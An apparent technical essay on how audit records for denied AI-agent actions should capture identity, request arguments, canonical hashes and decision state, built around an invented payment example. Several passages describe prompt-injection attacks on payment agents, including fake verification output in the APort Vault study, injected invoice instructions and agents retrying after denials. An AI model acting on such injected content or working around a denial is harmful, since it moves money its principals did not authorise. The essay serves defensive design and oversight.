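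Some links in a chain may have no token. Sweeney (2026) raised the case of chains where some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens, in an IETF mailing list reply to Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal for a working group on agent auditing. If Dana gave her instruction in a chat program that recognised her by a cookie, the chat program's own report might be the only evidence linking her to buyer-7. The record can include such a link but should mark it as unverified.

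### The architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz

In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the user's software, the agent and the external service each produce records of their own behaviour. A shared trace identifier and references to earlier events connect these records, so an auditor can follow a task from the user's instruction to its result. The draft proposes four types:

| Record type | What it captures | In the example |
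|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals and other exchanges with a user, and dialogue between agents | Dana's instruction to pay the invoice |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits | Buyer-7 passing the payment to pay-2 |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as an approval or an expiry | Dana extending buyer-7's access |
| Action | A system event at the boundary where the action took effect | A completed payment |

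It isn't clear where a denied payment belongs in the draft's records. The payment never took effect, and the sample action record has no field for a decision or an outcome. The denial doesn't change buyer-7's permissions either. Interaction records cover refusals, but these seem to be refusals by a person, not by an automatic control. The best fit is the draft's more general duty for tools and services to record each request as they observed it, whatever the agent reports. This would cover denied requests if the service writes the record before it checks permissions, or regardless of the result. Adding an outcome field to the action record would be a simple fix, and there is still time to do it because the draft is an individual submission with provisional formats.

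### What to keep for a later check

The identity part of buyer-7's record should hold more than a name, because an investigator may want to repeat the gateway's check months after the denial.

| Field | Buyer-7's denial |
|---|---|
| Claimed name | buyer-7 |
| Authenticated identifier | Trust domain company.example, path agents/buyer-7 |
| Method | HTTP Message Signature with a Workload Identity Token |
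| Key identifier | Hash of buyer-7's public key |
| Signature and signed text | Copies, or a reference to where the company keeps them |
| Nonce | The random value from the request |
| Verification result | Passed, or the name of the check that failed |
| Key status | Identity token valid on arrival; no known theft or revocation |
| Delegation chain | Dana (user), buyer-7 (current actor); hash of the access token |

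Salowey and Sheffer forbid the standard's key identifier field because the public key is already in the identity token, and a second reference to it could cause confusion. The key identifier therefore has to be computed. A hash of the public key gives investigators a short value to search for.

The signature algorithm determines whether a hash of the signed text is enough to check the signature. Salowey and Sheffer use ES256 and Ed25519 in their examples. An ES256 verifier works from a hash of the text, so a log that holds only this hash still allows the mathematical check, but an Ed25519 verifier needs the text itself. Even with ES256, someone must keep the text, or an investigator will know that buyer-7's key signed something but not what it was. The text contains only a digest of the request's body, so the company can let an auditor check the signature without revealing the payment details.

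By the time of an investigation, the identity token will have expired, so a check against the current date would fail for every old request. The issuer may also have changed its signing key, so the company should keep the issuer's old public keys. It should also record when each request arrived by the gateway's clock, because the sender sets the creation time in the signature and could set it incorrectly.

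Keeping all this evidence conflicts with another security rule. Campbell and Schwenkschuster forbid software from logging raw proof tokens by default, because an attacker with access to the log might reuse one, especially in the few minutes before it expires. One compromise is to put a hash of the token in the denial record immediately and keep the token in a more restricted store, perhaps moving it to the archive only after it has expired. The same precaution makes sense for signed HTTP requests, which an attacker could also resend until they expire.

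### When the name is in doubt

After a failed authentication, the record should mark the claimed name as unverified and leave the authenticated field empty. It should also include the exact check that failed, since the reply to the sender will often omit it. Salowey and Sheffer require servers to answer any failed authentication with status code 400 and forbid them to reveal whether the identity token or the signature was at fault. Malformed requests commonly get 400 too, and Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend 401 for an invalid proof token, so the status code does not reliably identify the cause.

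The type of check that failed can suggest the cause. An expired identity token may mean only that buyer-7's software was late renewing it. If the identity token is valid but the signature is not, a proxy may have altered the request, or someone may have copied the token without obtaining the key. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat the claimed name as genuine. Black wants denials to lower an agent's trust score, and if unverified names counted, an attacker could ruin buyer-7's score by sending badly signed requests in its name.

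A stolen key is hard to notice because requests signed with it pass every check. The record will correctly state that the gateway verified the agent's signature, although the agent may not have made the request. Once the company discovers the theft, it should leave the old entries as they are and add a new one that identifies the key and the likely time of the theft. Investigators can then search for every request signed with that key. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend a separate key for each identity token, which would narrow the search to the lifetime of one token. Kasselman and colleagues say that storing keys in dedicated hardware makes theft less likely, but they do not require it.

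A shared service account provides a genuine name, but one too broad to identify a single agent. Suppose buyer-7, buyer-8 and buyer-9 all authenticate as "purchasing". The gateway can verify that account but cannot reliably tell which agent sent the request. A label inside the request might help, but it would be a claimed name, since any of the three could write any label. Sharing the account could even have caused the denial, because the 6,100 euros already spent might be the total for all three agents rather than buyer-7's alone. Campbell and Schwenkschuster require a separate key for each workload identifier, but this does not help if the company has given all three agents the same identifier.

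In a replay attack, an attacker captures a signed request and sends it again, without needing to know the key. Proxies that decrypt traffic are well placed to do this. The nonce lets a server recognise the copy only if that server has seen the original. If the servers in a cluster do not share their lists of nonces, a copy sent to a different server can succeed. For this reason, Salowey and Sheffer do not claim replay protection as a goal.

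The nonce helps an investigator distinguish a new request from a copy. If buyer-7 tries the payment again, its software should sign a new request with a new nonce. Two denials with the same nonce mean that the original bytes were sent again, perhaps by an attacker or by a network library that retried after a timeout.

Servers should remember the nonces of denied requests as well as allowed ones. Suppose S was an approved payee and buyer-7's request, sent two minutes before midnight, broke only the daily cap. A copy sent just after midnight, when the cap had reset, might succeed if the signature was still valid and the server had forgotten the nonce.

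Some agents run for only a few seconds and no longer exist when anyone reads the log. An investigator can still check their signatures using only the public key, but can't examine their memory or settings. If the company later gives another agent the same name, the name may not be enough to identify the first one, but the key identifier would distinguish them. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow for attestation, which is evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. They consider the absence of such evidence worth recording.

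### What a signature does not show

Digital signatures on an agent's requests provide non-repudiation only to the extent that nobody else could use the key. Non-repudiation means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. Buyer-7's operator or an intruder on the same machine may be able to copy the key or make the agent's software sign something, and the signature would not show whether the agent, the operator or an intruder was responsible.

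The signature is also poor evidence of intent. Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, since a malicious prompt could cause it to disclose them. The software around the model therefore signs requests, and it typically signs any tool call the model produces. If a hidden instruction in an invoice led the model to request the payment to S, the signature would be just as valid as if Dana had asked for the payment.

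Dana has signed nothing in the example. The access token shows that an authorization server treated her as having delegated some authority to buyer-7, but not that she wanted to pay this supplier this amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that users express intent in a verifiable form, such as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. Linking the denial record to Dana's instruction would let an investigator compare the two. An approval that Dana clicks in the agent's own interface is weaker, and Kasselman and colleagues do not accept it as authorization unless it is bound to a grant from the authorization server.

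### The enforcement point's signature

The gateway's signature on the denial record is evidence that the gateway recorded this request and denial. Buyer-7's signature cannot show either, because buyer-7's software made it before the gateway received anything. But a record with only the gateway's signature is weak evidence that buyer-7 made the request, since the gateway's operator could have invented it. A full record needs both signatures, from separate keys. IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) says that the draft by Kasselman and colleagues defines no signed record of the decision.

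Kühlewind and Birkholz want the format for action records to distinguish the recorder's signing identity from the agent's when the two are separate components. They argue that an agent that records its own actions can produce useful data but cannot, by itself, give non-repudiation to a third party. They allow an agent's host program to act as the recorder, which is simpler to set up, but warn that the recorder may then collude with the agent. Their remedies are an independent recorder or registration in an outside log that issues receipts.

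Even separate keys may not convince an outsider. Buyer-7's company runs the agent, the gateway and the log, so it could in principle produce both signatures. The signatures would help settle a dispute between Dana and the security team, but supplier S would have less reason to trust them. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of collusion among the operators of all the roles, or of a service that refuses to record what happened.

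If another company runs the gateway, buyer-7's company may want its own evidence of a denial. In Salowey and Sheffer's draft, a client can demand a signed reply, which must repeat the request's nonce so that it cannot pass for the answer to a different request. Errors can be signed too, and both signed replies in the draft's examples are errors. With a signed denial, buyer-7's company could prove that the gateway had turned the payment down, even if the gateway's log later lacked the entry. The client has to demand the signature in its request. Otherwise, a proxy could strip the signature from the reply, and buyer-7's software would have to accept the unsigned version.

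## Action context: recording what was attempted

Verified signatures can show who sent buyer-7's request and which gateway denied it. A reviewer also needs to know what buyer-7 tried to do, so the record should separately list the operation (pay), the resource (supplier S's account) and the arguments that determine the action's effect (here, the recipient and the amount of 4,800 euros).

"Payment denied" gives only the operation, so a reviewer can't tell what buyer-7 requested or whether the denial was correct. If buyer-7 had asked to pay S 3,000 euros, the day's total would have been 9,100, and the request would have broken only rule 2. A payment of 4,800 euros to an approved supplier would have broken only rule 5. A payment of 3,000 euros to an approved supplier would have broken neither rule, so denying it would have been a mistake.

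### Which arguments to keep

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, give an email's recipient as an example of an argument that determines an action's effect. Their sample log record for an email contains the recipient's address and a short hash of the attachment instead of the file itself.

It isn't always obvious which arguments determine an action's effect. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on blocking unauthorised arguments, calls an argument "authority-bearing" if changing it can change a call's principal, recipient, resource or execution authority. For an email tool, the recipient and attachment are authority-bearing, while the subject and body count as content. This distinction may be a good way to decide which values need the strictest checks, but a denial record needs more than the authority-bearing arguments.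 Changing a payment's amount changes neither the recipient nor the resource, so buyer-7's 4,800 euros would probably count as content. The paper also treats a file's path as authority-bearing but not the text the agent writes to it, although that text could be a harmless note or a new list of approved payees.

Software that guesses each argument's role will also miss some. In a test on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, the paper's method missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. It is safer for a denial record to keep every argument, with short values in full and long ones as hashes.

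Tool developers could make the resource easier to record by declaring what each tool accesses. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool declares which resources it reads and writes, as patterns over its arguments. A calendar tool, for example, declares that it changes the event whose identifier it receives. If the payment tool had a similar declaration, the gateway could fill in S's account without guessing from the argument names.

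### One canonical form for each request

An investigator may want to know whether two records concern the same request, or whether a stored copy matches what the gateway evaluated. Comparing hashes is quick, but works only if everyone hashes the same bytes. These two requests mean the same thing:

```
{"recipient": "S", "amount": 4800, "currency": "EUR"}
{"amount":4800,"currency":"EUR","recipient":"S"}
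```

The spacing and the order of the fields differ, so the two lines have different hashes, and a signature made over the first would fail on the second. Software often changes these details when it reads a message and writes it out again, for example to store it in a database. A canonical form is one agreed way to write the same data. A system that converts every request to this form before hashing or signing gets the same result for both lines.

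Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record of each authorization decision that includes a hash of the request's canonical form. A companion draft, *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (2026), gives the procedure:

1. Remove values that change from one attempt to the next, such as request identifiers, timestamps and idempotency keys (values that let a server recognise a repeated request).
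2. Remove credentials, such as API keys.
3. Sort the fields by name, remove unnecessary spaces and encode the text as UTF-8 bytes.

The first step gives a retry the same hash as the original, but it could remove too much. If a payment tool used a field called "timestamp" for the payment date, requests to pay S today and in December might have the same hash. An operator should check the list of removed fields against each tool's arguments.

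Munoz warns that programs may still differ in how they write numbers and Unicode characters, and recommends checking them against published test cases. Canonical form standardises only how a request is written, so a request for 4,800 euros and one for 480,000 cents would have different hashes, as would requests that identify S by name and by account number. The record therefore needs the readable arguments as well as the hash.

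Buyer-7's HTTP Message Signature covers a digest of the body exactly as buyer-7 sent it, so the gateway has to check the signature before converting anything. The gateway should also keep the original bytes, because an investigator could not repeat the check on a rewritten copy.

A hash provides little secrecy when the request is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that buyer-7 tried to pay S could hash a request for every likely amount and look for a match. Where this matters, Munoz recommends salted or keyed hashes.

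### Denied requests in Munoz's drafts

Munoz calls the signed record a Permit, even though its decision field can be allow, deny or challenge. A Permit for buyer-7's denial would record the requester, the resource, the action name and the decision. It would also record the policy version, which the draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not require.

The hash of the canonical request fits denials less well. Munoz defines it over the request "that will be dispatched", and the accompanying software fixes the value when it sends the request, which never happens after a denial. The draft lists the hash among the minimum contents of a Permit, but its wording elsewhere implies that the value can be empty, so a developer could reasonably leave it out of every denial. The Permit also has a request fingerprint, a second hash used to recognise repeated requests. A denial could include this fingerprint,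 but Munoz says it does not commit to the exact bytes.

The drafts also put some details in a second signed record, the Closure Record, which reports what happened after the request went out and is mandatory only for allowed requests. The Permit's hash covers only the body of a web request. Munoz suggests that deployments that need to cover more can put a signature over the method, path and headers in the Closure Record. A request to read an invoice and a request to delete it may both have an empty body and differ only in their method. If the control denied the deletion, there would be no Closure Record to hold that signature, and only the action's name in the Permit would distinguish the two requests.

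The design in Munoz's drafts records that a denial happened but does not reliably identify the denied request. Two changes would fix most of this: computing the hash when the decision point evaluates the request, whatever the verdict, and allowing the optional signature in the Permit. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype that writes a canonical record for every operation, allowed or denied, with the inputs, version identifiers, decision and reason code. Munoz's drafts are individual submissions, last revised in July 2026, and Munoz works for Keel API, which publishes the software they describe.

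### Observed and asserted context

Other details help a reviewer understand where an attempt came from. Observed details are those the gateway detected directly or obtained from a component the agent does not control, while asserted details are those the agent supplied and nobody checked. The values below extend the invented example.

| Field | Buyer-7's denial | Observed or asserted |
|---|---|---|
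| Operation, resource and arguments | Pay 4,800 euros to S | Observed in the call |
| Tool name and version | Payment tool, version 3 | Observed, if the gateway gets the version from the tool server |
| Session | The connection buyer-7 opened at 9:00 | Observed, if the gateway created the session |
| Correlation identifier | A value assigned on arrival | Observed; any identifier from the agent is asserted |
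| Task | Pay this week's invoices | Asserted, unless a trusted component issued the task identifier |
| Declared purpose | "Office chairs" | Asserted |
| Untrusted content | An emailed invoice, with its hash | Observed that buyer-7 fetched it; its influence is an inference |

Even an observed argument shows only what the request contained. The gateway can establish that buyer-7 requested a payment of 4,800 euros, but not that S's invoice was for that amount.

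The tool's version matters because the meaning of an argument can change between versions. If version 2 of the payment tool took amounts in cents and version 3 takes them in euros, an amount of 4800 would mean 48 euros in version 2 and 4,800 euros in version 3.

Zhao and colleagues use a hypothetical audit to show why a correlation identifier is useful. An auditor must decide whether a person approved an email before an agent sent it. The agent's log entry has no correlation identifier and doesn't refer to an approval, and the authorization server's log for that hour is lost, so the auditor can't tell. The gateway should assign its own identifier and record the agent's separately, because a faulty or compromised agent could reuse an identifier from another task.

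Munoz describes software that marks whether the requester's identity came from its credential or from its own statement. By default, a rule that depends on an unverified identity can neither allow a request nor exempt it from a denial. A company could treat tasks and purposes the same way. However, the mark in Munoz's software is outside the signed part of the record, so someone could change it without invalidating the signature. The signature on a denial record should cover these marks too.

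*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides evidence of what can happen when a model accepts an assertion as fact. The study began with a public contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden transfers. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, with and without the kind of policy check that *Before the Tool Call* proposes. In 103 of the attacks, the message included fake output from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. When Uchibeke replayed the attackers' full conversations without the check, 111 runs of these attacks, across seven models, ended in a transfer to an unapproved recipient. With the check, none did, because the check compared the recipient with the approved list and ignored the conversation.

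A denial record could contain the same mistake the models made. If buyer-7's conversation contains a claim that S has passed verification, the gateway should record the verification as observed only if it appears in the verification tool's own log.

The declared purpose is still worth keeping, because an investigator can follow up on a mismatch between it and the action. The untrusted content is worth keeping too. If buyer-7 fetches email through the gateway, the gateway can record which invoice arrived shortly before the payment request. But buyer-7 may have read a dozen other documents that morning, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the invoice prompted the request.

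### Denied calls and denied tasks

An agent can make several calls while working on one task. *APort Vault* counts both calls and evaluations, where an evaluation is one attack replayed against one model. It has five policy levels. At levels 2 to 4, the agent is allowed to pay certain recipients under certain conditions. At level 5, the strictest, it is not allowed to make any payments, even though it is prompted to call the transfer tool and told that a guard will intercept the call.

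| Level | Transfer calls checked | Denied calls | Evaluations with a denial | Evaluations with a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 683 | 106 | 106 | 553 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 24,951 | 79 | 64 | 24,814 |
| 5 | 9,385 | 9,385 | 4,960 | 0 |

At level 5, the 4,960 evaluations with a denial produced 9,385 denied calls, about 1.9 each. Uchibeke concludes that models frequently called the tool again after a denial, but some of the extra calls may have another explanation. Many replays used the attacker's whole series of messages, so a later message could have prompted a new call. A model may also have requested several transfers before it saw any reply. The totals do not separate these cases, but a log could if it recorded the time of each call and the message before it.

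At levels 2 to 4, the check denied 187 calls: 148 for an unapproved recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing audit code. These calls came from 172 evaluations. The agent also made a successful payment in 15 of those evaluations, which leaves 157 with a denial and no payment. A manager who asked how many tasks the control had stopped could be given any of these three numbers, but only 157 comes close to the answer.

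These results are limited as evidence about denials. Every request came from an attack, so the results don't show how often the check would block legitimate payments. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the check. Others can recompute the number of denied calls from the public data, but it omits the reason codes, so they can't verify the split by cause.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports denials on ordinary customer service tasks. In an airline simulation, the control denied 93 calls in 68 of 600 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. In a retail simulation, it denied 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 trials, and the agent completed the task in 108 of those 131. Agents most often erred by acting before retrieving required information or obtaining confirmation. An agent can often correct this by doing the missing step and trying again.

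A company should report denied calls and denied tasks separately. If an agent got stuck in a loop and requested the same payment 500 times, a count of calls alone would make one unpaid invoice look like a major attack. A count of tasks alone would hide an attacker who tried to pay 50 different recipients within a single task.

### How to link retries

Each denied call needs its own record, linked to related attempts. The nonce links exact copies of buyer-7's request. The gateway can link a new request for the same payment by its canonical hash, which stays the same if canonicalization removes the values that change with each request.

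Neither method finds a retry if the agent has changed the request. After the denial, buyer-7 might split the payment in two, or ask for 3,000 euros instead of 4,800, perhaps because the reply mentioned the daily cap. The hashes would then differ, and the gateway would have to link the attempts by task, requester, operation and resource.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) instead describes a system that stores the arguments of any call that fails a check, then flags any call in the next 30 seconds whose text arguments overlap with them. This would catch a quick second attempt to pay S a smaller amount, but it would miss one made a minute later. It could also flag an unrelated request that named S. The system can still allow a flagged call, which seems right, since a changed request may be an honest correction.

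Some retries follow a person's approval. OpenID Foundation's *ARAP* (2026) defines a "requestable denial", which signals to the enforcement point that someone can apply for the denied access. Approval usually does not itself permit the action, and the enforcement point has to query the decision point again. Even if a manager approved S as a payee, buyer-7's second request could still exceed the daily cap and be denied. The record of that second denial should point to the first denial and to the approval, or a reviewer might think the approval had not been applied.

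The record should include the identifier of the earlier denial and the basis for the link, such as "same canonical hash" or "same task and recipient". The gateway should establish the link itself, because an agent's claim that a call is a retry is unverified. An attacker can avoid links based on sessions and tasks by starting new sessions or tasks, so investigators should be able to search for all denied payments to S across every session and agent.

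## System state: recording what the decision depended on

Explaining a denial requires more than a record of who asked for a payment and what they asked for, because the same payment might go through on another day. Buyer-7's request broke rules 2 and 5 only because, at that moment, S was not on the company's approved list and buyer-7 had already spent 6,100 euros.

### The decision as a function

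A decision point's work can be written as a function:

```
verdict = f(policy version, request, decision inputs)
```

The decision inputs are every value the decision point read to reach its verdict. Strictly, this includes the request's own values, but the formula lists the request separately because it comes from the agent and the other values come from the company's systems. For buyer-7:

```
f(version 12;
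  pay 4,800 euros to S;
  S not on the list, 6,100 euros spent today) = deny
```

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) uses the same form for Agent-Lock, a control for agents that respond to security incidents. Agent-Lock's rule engine takes a policy set, an action and the organisation's state, and returns allow, block or escalate to a person.

Replay means running the recorded policy version on the recorded request and the snapshot, which is the stored set of decision inputs. The snapshot is sufficient if replay returns the recorded verdict, so it needs every input the decision point read and nothing else. The company's bank balance doesn't belong in buyer-7's snapshot, and neither do the invoices behind the 6,100 euros if the decision point read only the total.

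A denial can pass this test even when the snapshot is incomplete. Many policies deny a request when a value is missing, so a replay with an empty snapshot may also return deny. A snapshot that lacked only the daily total would still give the right verdict for buyer-7, because rule 2 alone stops the payment. Replay software should therefore report an error when the policy reads a value that the snapshot lacks. It should also compare which rules failed, as well as the verdict.

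The order of evaluation can affect what the function reads. Agent-Lock runs quick checks before slow lookups, and a decision point built this way might stop at rule 2 without reading the daily total. The snapshot would then correctly omit the 6,100 euros and replay would still work, but Dana would not learn about the cap from the record.

### The same request a week later

Suppose that a week after the denial, someone has approved S and the finance team has reversed 1,200 euros of that day's payments. An auditor who runs version 12 on current data gets a different verdict:

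| Run | S approved? | Already spent that day | Total with this payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | No | 6,100 euros | 10,900 euros | Deny |
| Replay on recorded inputs | No | 6,100 euros | 10,900 euros | Deny |
| Same policy on current data | Yes | 4,900 euros | 9,700 euros | Allow |

The auditor might conclude that the control had malfunctioned, although the denial was right. The auditor used the correct policy version and queried the ledger for the correct day, but the ledger returned the corrected total for that day instead of the total the decision point had read. If the ledger stores each reversal as a new entry with its own date, the auditor can get 6,100 by adding up only the entries that existed at the time of the denial.

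"Replay" has a different meaning in Styra DAS, a commercial management console for Open Policy Agent (OPA), which is an open-source policy engine that can serve as a decision point. According to Styra's *Overview*, the replay button runs the logged input on the current policy version. This shows how a policy change would affect past requests, and Addington recommends a similar test on archived cases before releasing new rules. But it can't confirm an old denial. If version 13 had removed rules 2 and 5, Styra's replay would allow buyer-7's payment.

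### Kinds of decision input

Rule 5 depends on the clock because the total resets each day. The record should contain the time the decision point used and its time zone, since a payment made just after midnight in Berlin still falls on the previous day in London. During replay, the software has to supply this recorded time instead of the current time. The time when a log server received the entry is a poor substitute. By default, OPA waits five to ten minutes before uploading new entries, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*.

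The 6,100 euros is a running total, which means little without the period it covers and what it includes, such as payments still in progress. Totals and counts over a moving period are harder to reconstruct. For example, Agent-Lock escalates to a person when an agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. A few seconds later, the oldest action may no longer count, and the same request could pass. The record must include the count and the exact start and end of the period.

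Two systems can list different groups for the same person at the same time. Suppose the payment policy also required Dana to belong to the purchasing department. The decision point might read her groups from a token issued when she logged in. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* warns that OPA doesn't receive later changes until the user logs in again and gets a new token. The snapshot should record the groups in the token, even if the staff directory listed different ones.

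Trust scores change with experience. Agent-Lock keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each source of evidence, such as a particular field in a particular log, and updates it after each incident:

```
new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome
```

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η sets how quickly the score changes. With an η of 0.1, one bad outcome lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.72. If the policy required 0.75, the same action would pass before that outcome and fail after it. In Addington's test with ten logs that contained malicious instructions, Agent-Lock blocked all ten resulting actions. With the trust check switched off, eight went through, so the verdict depended on the score in most of these cases.

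The score alone is enough for replay. To check whether the score was right, an investigator also needs the version of the scoring method, including η, and the earlier outcomes. The record must contain the score from before the decision. Agent-Lock's published algorithm updates the scores before it logs an allowed action, so a logging function that looked up the score at that point would record the wrong value. Black's proposal to lower an agent's trust score after a denial would create the same risk for denial records.

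Responses from outside services often can't be retrieved later. If the payment control queries a screening service to check whether S is under sanctions, the same query may return a different response tomorrow, and the service may not keep old responses. The record should contain the query, the response and the time. If the control denied the payment because the service didn't respond, the missing response is also a decision input.

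### What Open Policy Agent logs

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can log every decision. OPA's *Decision Logs* lists the fields of an entry, which include the query's input, the result, the time and the revision of each bundle in use. A bundle is a package of policy and data that OPA downloads from a central server. Its revision is text in the bundle's manifest, such as the Git commit hash in an example from OPA's *Management APIs*. One revision could therefore identify both policy version 12 and the list of approved payees that arrived with it. NVIDIA's *Policy Engine* describes a bundle that contains both access rules and users' roles.

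Another field, `nd_builtin_cache`, stores the arguments and result of each lookup that may return something different next time, such as a web request made while OPA evaluates the policy. Its stated purpose is debugging and replay. Styra's *Preview API* accepts a cache in this form and uses the stored results in place of real lookups, so a tester can rerun an old policy with the results it received at the time of the original decision.

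However, OPA leaves this cache off by default. Even when the cache is on, OPA removes it from any entry that would exceed the upload limit (32,768 compressed bytes by default). Long answers from outside services are the most likely to push an entry over the limit, so they are also the most likely to be missing. No documented field records this removal, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether OPA dropped the cache or the policy made no lookups.

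Whether the log contains a particular value depends on how the value reached OPA. Open Policy Agent describes five routes:

| Route | How old the value may be | Where the log holds it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's login token | As old as the last login | Input |
| Sent by the calling software with the query | As old as that software's copy | Input |
| In a bundle | As old as the delays in copying and downloading it | Bundle revision only |
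| Pushed into OPA's memory by another program | As old as the delays in copying and pushing it | No field |
| Looked up during evaluation | Current, unless the answer was cached | `nd_builtin_cache`, if it is on |

Pushed data leaves the most serious gap. If the company pushed updates to its payee list, the log would contain neither S's status nor the list's version. A policy author could fix this by having the policy return the list's version in its result, which OPA logs.

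Operators can also mask sensitive values before upload. OPA lists the masked fields in the entry, so an investigator knows what is missing, but the policy may not run without their values. For login tokens, Styra suggests masking the token but logging its decoded contents in a separate field, which the policy reads during replay. In Styra's sample code, this skips the check of the token's signature, so the replay tests the access rules but not whether the token was genuine.

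### Copies, references and hashes

A log can record what a decision depended on as a full copy, a reference, or only a hash. OPA's log contains a full copy of the input and a reference to the policy. The three options use different amounts of resources and fail in different ways.

A full copy makes the record self-contained. It suits short values such as "6,100 euros", but copying a list of 5,000 payees into every entry would waste space and reveal the company's suppliers to everyone who can read the log. The full value can't be recovered from the log if software shortens or masks the copy, or if the company deletes the log too soon. By default, Styra keeps decision logs searchable for three days and archived for 14, so the auditor who arrived after a week would have to retrieve buyer-7's entry from the archive.

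A reference is a version number or timestamp that points to a store of old versions. It takes up little space, and thousands of records can point to the same stored list. But it is useless if the store has deleted that version or the investigator can't reach it. Styra's *Using External Bundles* warns that replay has no access to policies and data in bundles that Styra doesn't manage, and may return incomplete results. A reference also fails if someone edits a stored version without changing its number.

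A hash is short, but it is useful only if someone has kept a copy of the data to compare with it. It also hides little when the value is easy to guess, such as a daily total.

For buyer-7, the company could copy the daily total and S's status in full and identify the policy by its version number and hash. The hash would show whether anyone had edited version 12 since the denial.

### Zanzibar's snapshots

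Google uses references on a very large scale. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe the system that decides who may view or edit items in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. They report that it stored more than two trillion permissions and handled about 4.2 million access checks a second at its peak. A single check may have to follow a long chain of groups within groups, so copying everything it read could use a lot of computing resources.

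Zanzibar keeps several versions of each permission, with a timestamp for each change. It evaluates every check at one snapshot timestamp, so all the database reads for that check include every change up to that time and none after it. All the servers working on the request also use a single timestamp for the configuration, which contains rules such as "every editor is also a viewer". For the decision function, the configuration timestamp identifies the policy version and the snapshot timestamp identifies the decision inputs. Together with the request, the two timestamps should be enough to replay the decision.

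Timestamps are enough only while the old permission versions exist. Zanzibar deletes versions older than a limit set separately for each group of data. An operator who relies on timestamps should keep the old versions for at least as long as the denial records.

The time of the request can't replace the snapshot timestamp. Zanzibar may use slightly older data to answer faster, and it rounds evaluation times up to a coarser unit, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share cached results.

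An application can send Zanzibar a zookie, a token that encodes a timestamp, to request data at least that recent. But Zanzibar may use a later snapshot for the check, so logging the request's zookie would not identify the snapshot used. When Zanzibar authorises a change to a document, its reply includes a zookie for the snapshot it used. Pang and colleagues describe no such token in the reply to a denied change, so the timestamp for a denial record would probably have to come from Zanzibar's own servers.

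### Stale state and timing gaps

Replay confirms that a verdict followed from its inputs, but not that the inputs were current. In an example from Open Policy Agent (OPA), a central server copies data from its source every five minutes and OPA downloads a new bundle every two minutes, so OPA's data can be up to seven minutes old. If a manager approved S at 10:00 and buyer-7 asked to pay at 10:05, OPA could still deny the payment under the old list. A replay would also return deny, because it would use the same old list.

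The delay can be much longer. Addington's design updates its register of computers hourly and caches the entries for up to 60 minutes. If the two delays add up, a value could be almost two hours old. Addington leaves tests with stale data to future work.

For each decision input, the record therefore needs both the time the decision point read the value and the time the value dates from. With both, an investigator could see that the denial at 10:05 used a list from 9:58 and that the approval came in between.

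Inputs from different systems can also combine into a state that never existed. Suppose the decision point reads the payee list at 10:05:00, when S is not on it, and a manager approves S at 10:05:01. At 10:05:02, another payment of 1,500 euros raises buyer-7's total from 4,600 to 6,100, and the decision point reads that total at 10:05:03. The record shows that the request broke both rules, but it would never have broken both at the same time. Between the approval and the other payment, it would have broken neither. Zanzibar's single timestamp prevents this problem for permissions, but not for a payment total, which would come from a separate ledger.

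A condition can also change between the verdict and its enforcement, a weakness security engineers call "time of check to time of use". This is most dangerous for allowed actions. With 6,100 euros already spent, two payments of 3,000 euros could each pass the cap check but together bring the total to 12,100. The decision point can prevent this by reserving each payment's amount in the same step as the check. The counter then includes money that has not moved yet. The record should show how much, because a later denial may depend on a reserved payment that eventually fails.

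The gap does less harm when the request is denied, since no money moves and the agent can ask again. But a second request might be checked against the same outdated list. The payment system could copy Zanzibar, which returns a token called a zookie when someone changes a permission. An application that sends the zookie with its next request gets data at least as recent as the change. The approval of S could produce a similar token for buyer-7 to send with its next attempt.

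With these times included, the state part of buyer-7's record might look like this:

| Field | Buyer-7's denial |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 12, with its hash |
| Decision time | 10:05:03, company time zone, by the decision point's clock |
| Payee status | S not on the list; list version 318, current at 9:58, read at 10:05:03 |
| Amount already spent | 6,100 euros since midnight, nothing reserved; read from the ledger at 10:05:03 |
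| Trust scores and outside answers | None read |
| Enforcement time | 10:05:04, by the gateway's clock |

### CATP's policy and action hashes

A record can also go wrong later, if software fills in missing details from current files. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, presents a control that prevents this for the policy and the action. CATP works with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, CATP does the following:

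1. It converts the request to a common format.
2. It loads the policy and applies the first rule that matches.
3. It hashes the policy and the converted action, and writes both hashes to a log entry with the decision.
4. It returns the decision, and lets an allowed action proceed only if the entry is safely on disk.

CATP can issue a signed receipt for the entry at any later time. It copies the two hashes from the entry instead of recalculating them from the current policy file. If buyer-7's company had used CATP and replaced version 12 with version 13 before requesting a receipt, the receipt would still contain the hash of version 12. When Zhou swapped the policy file in a test, CATP refused to sign a receipt against the new file, as intended.

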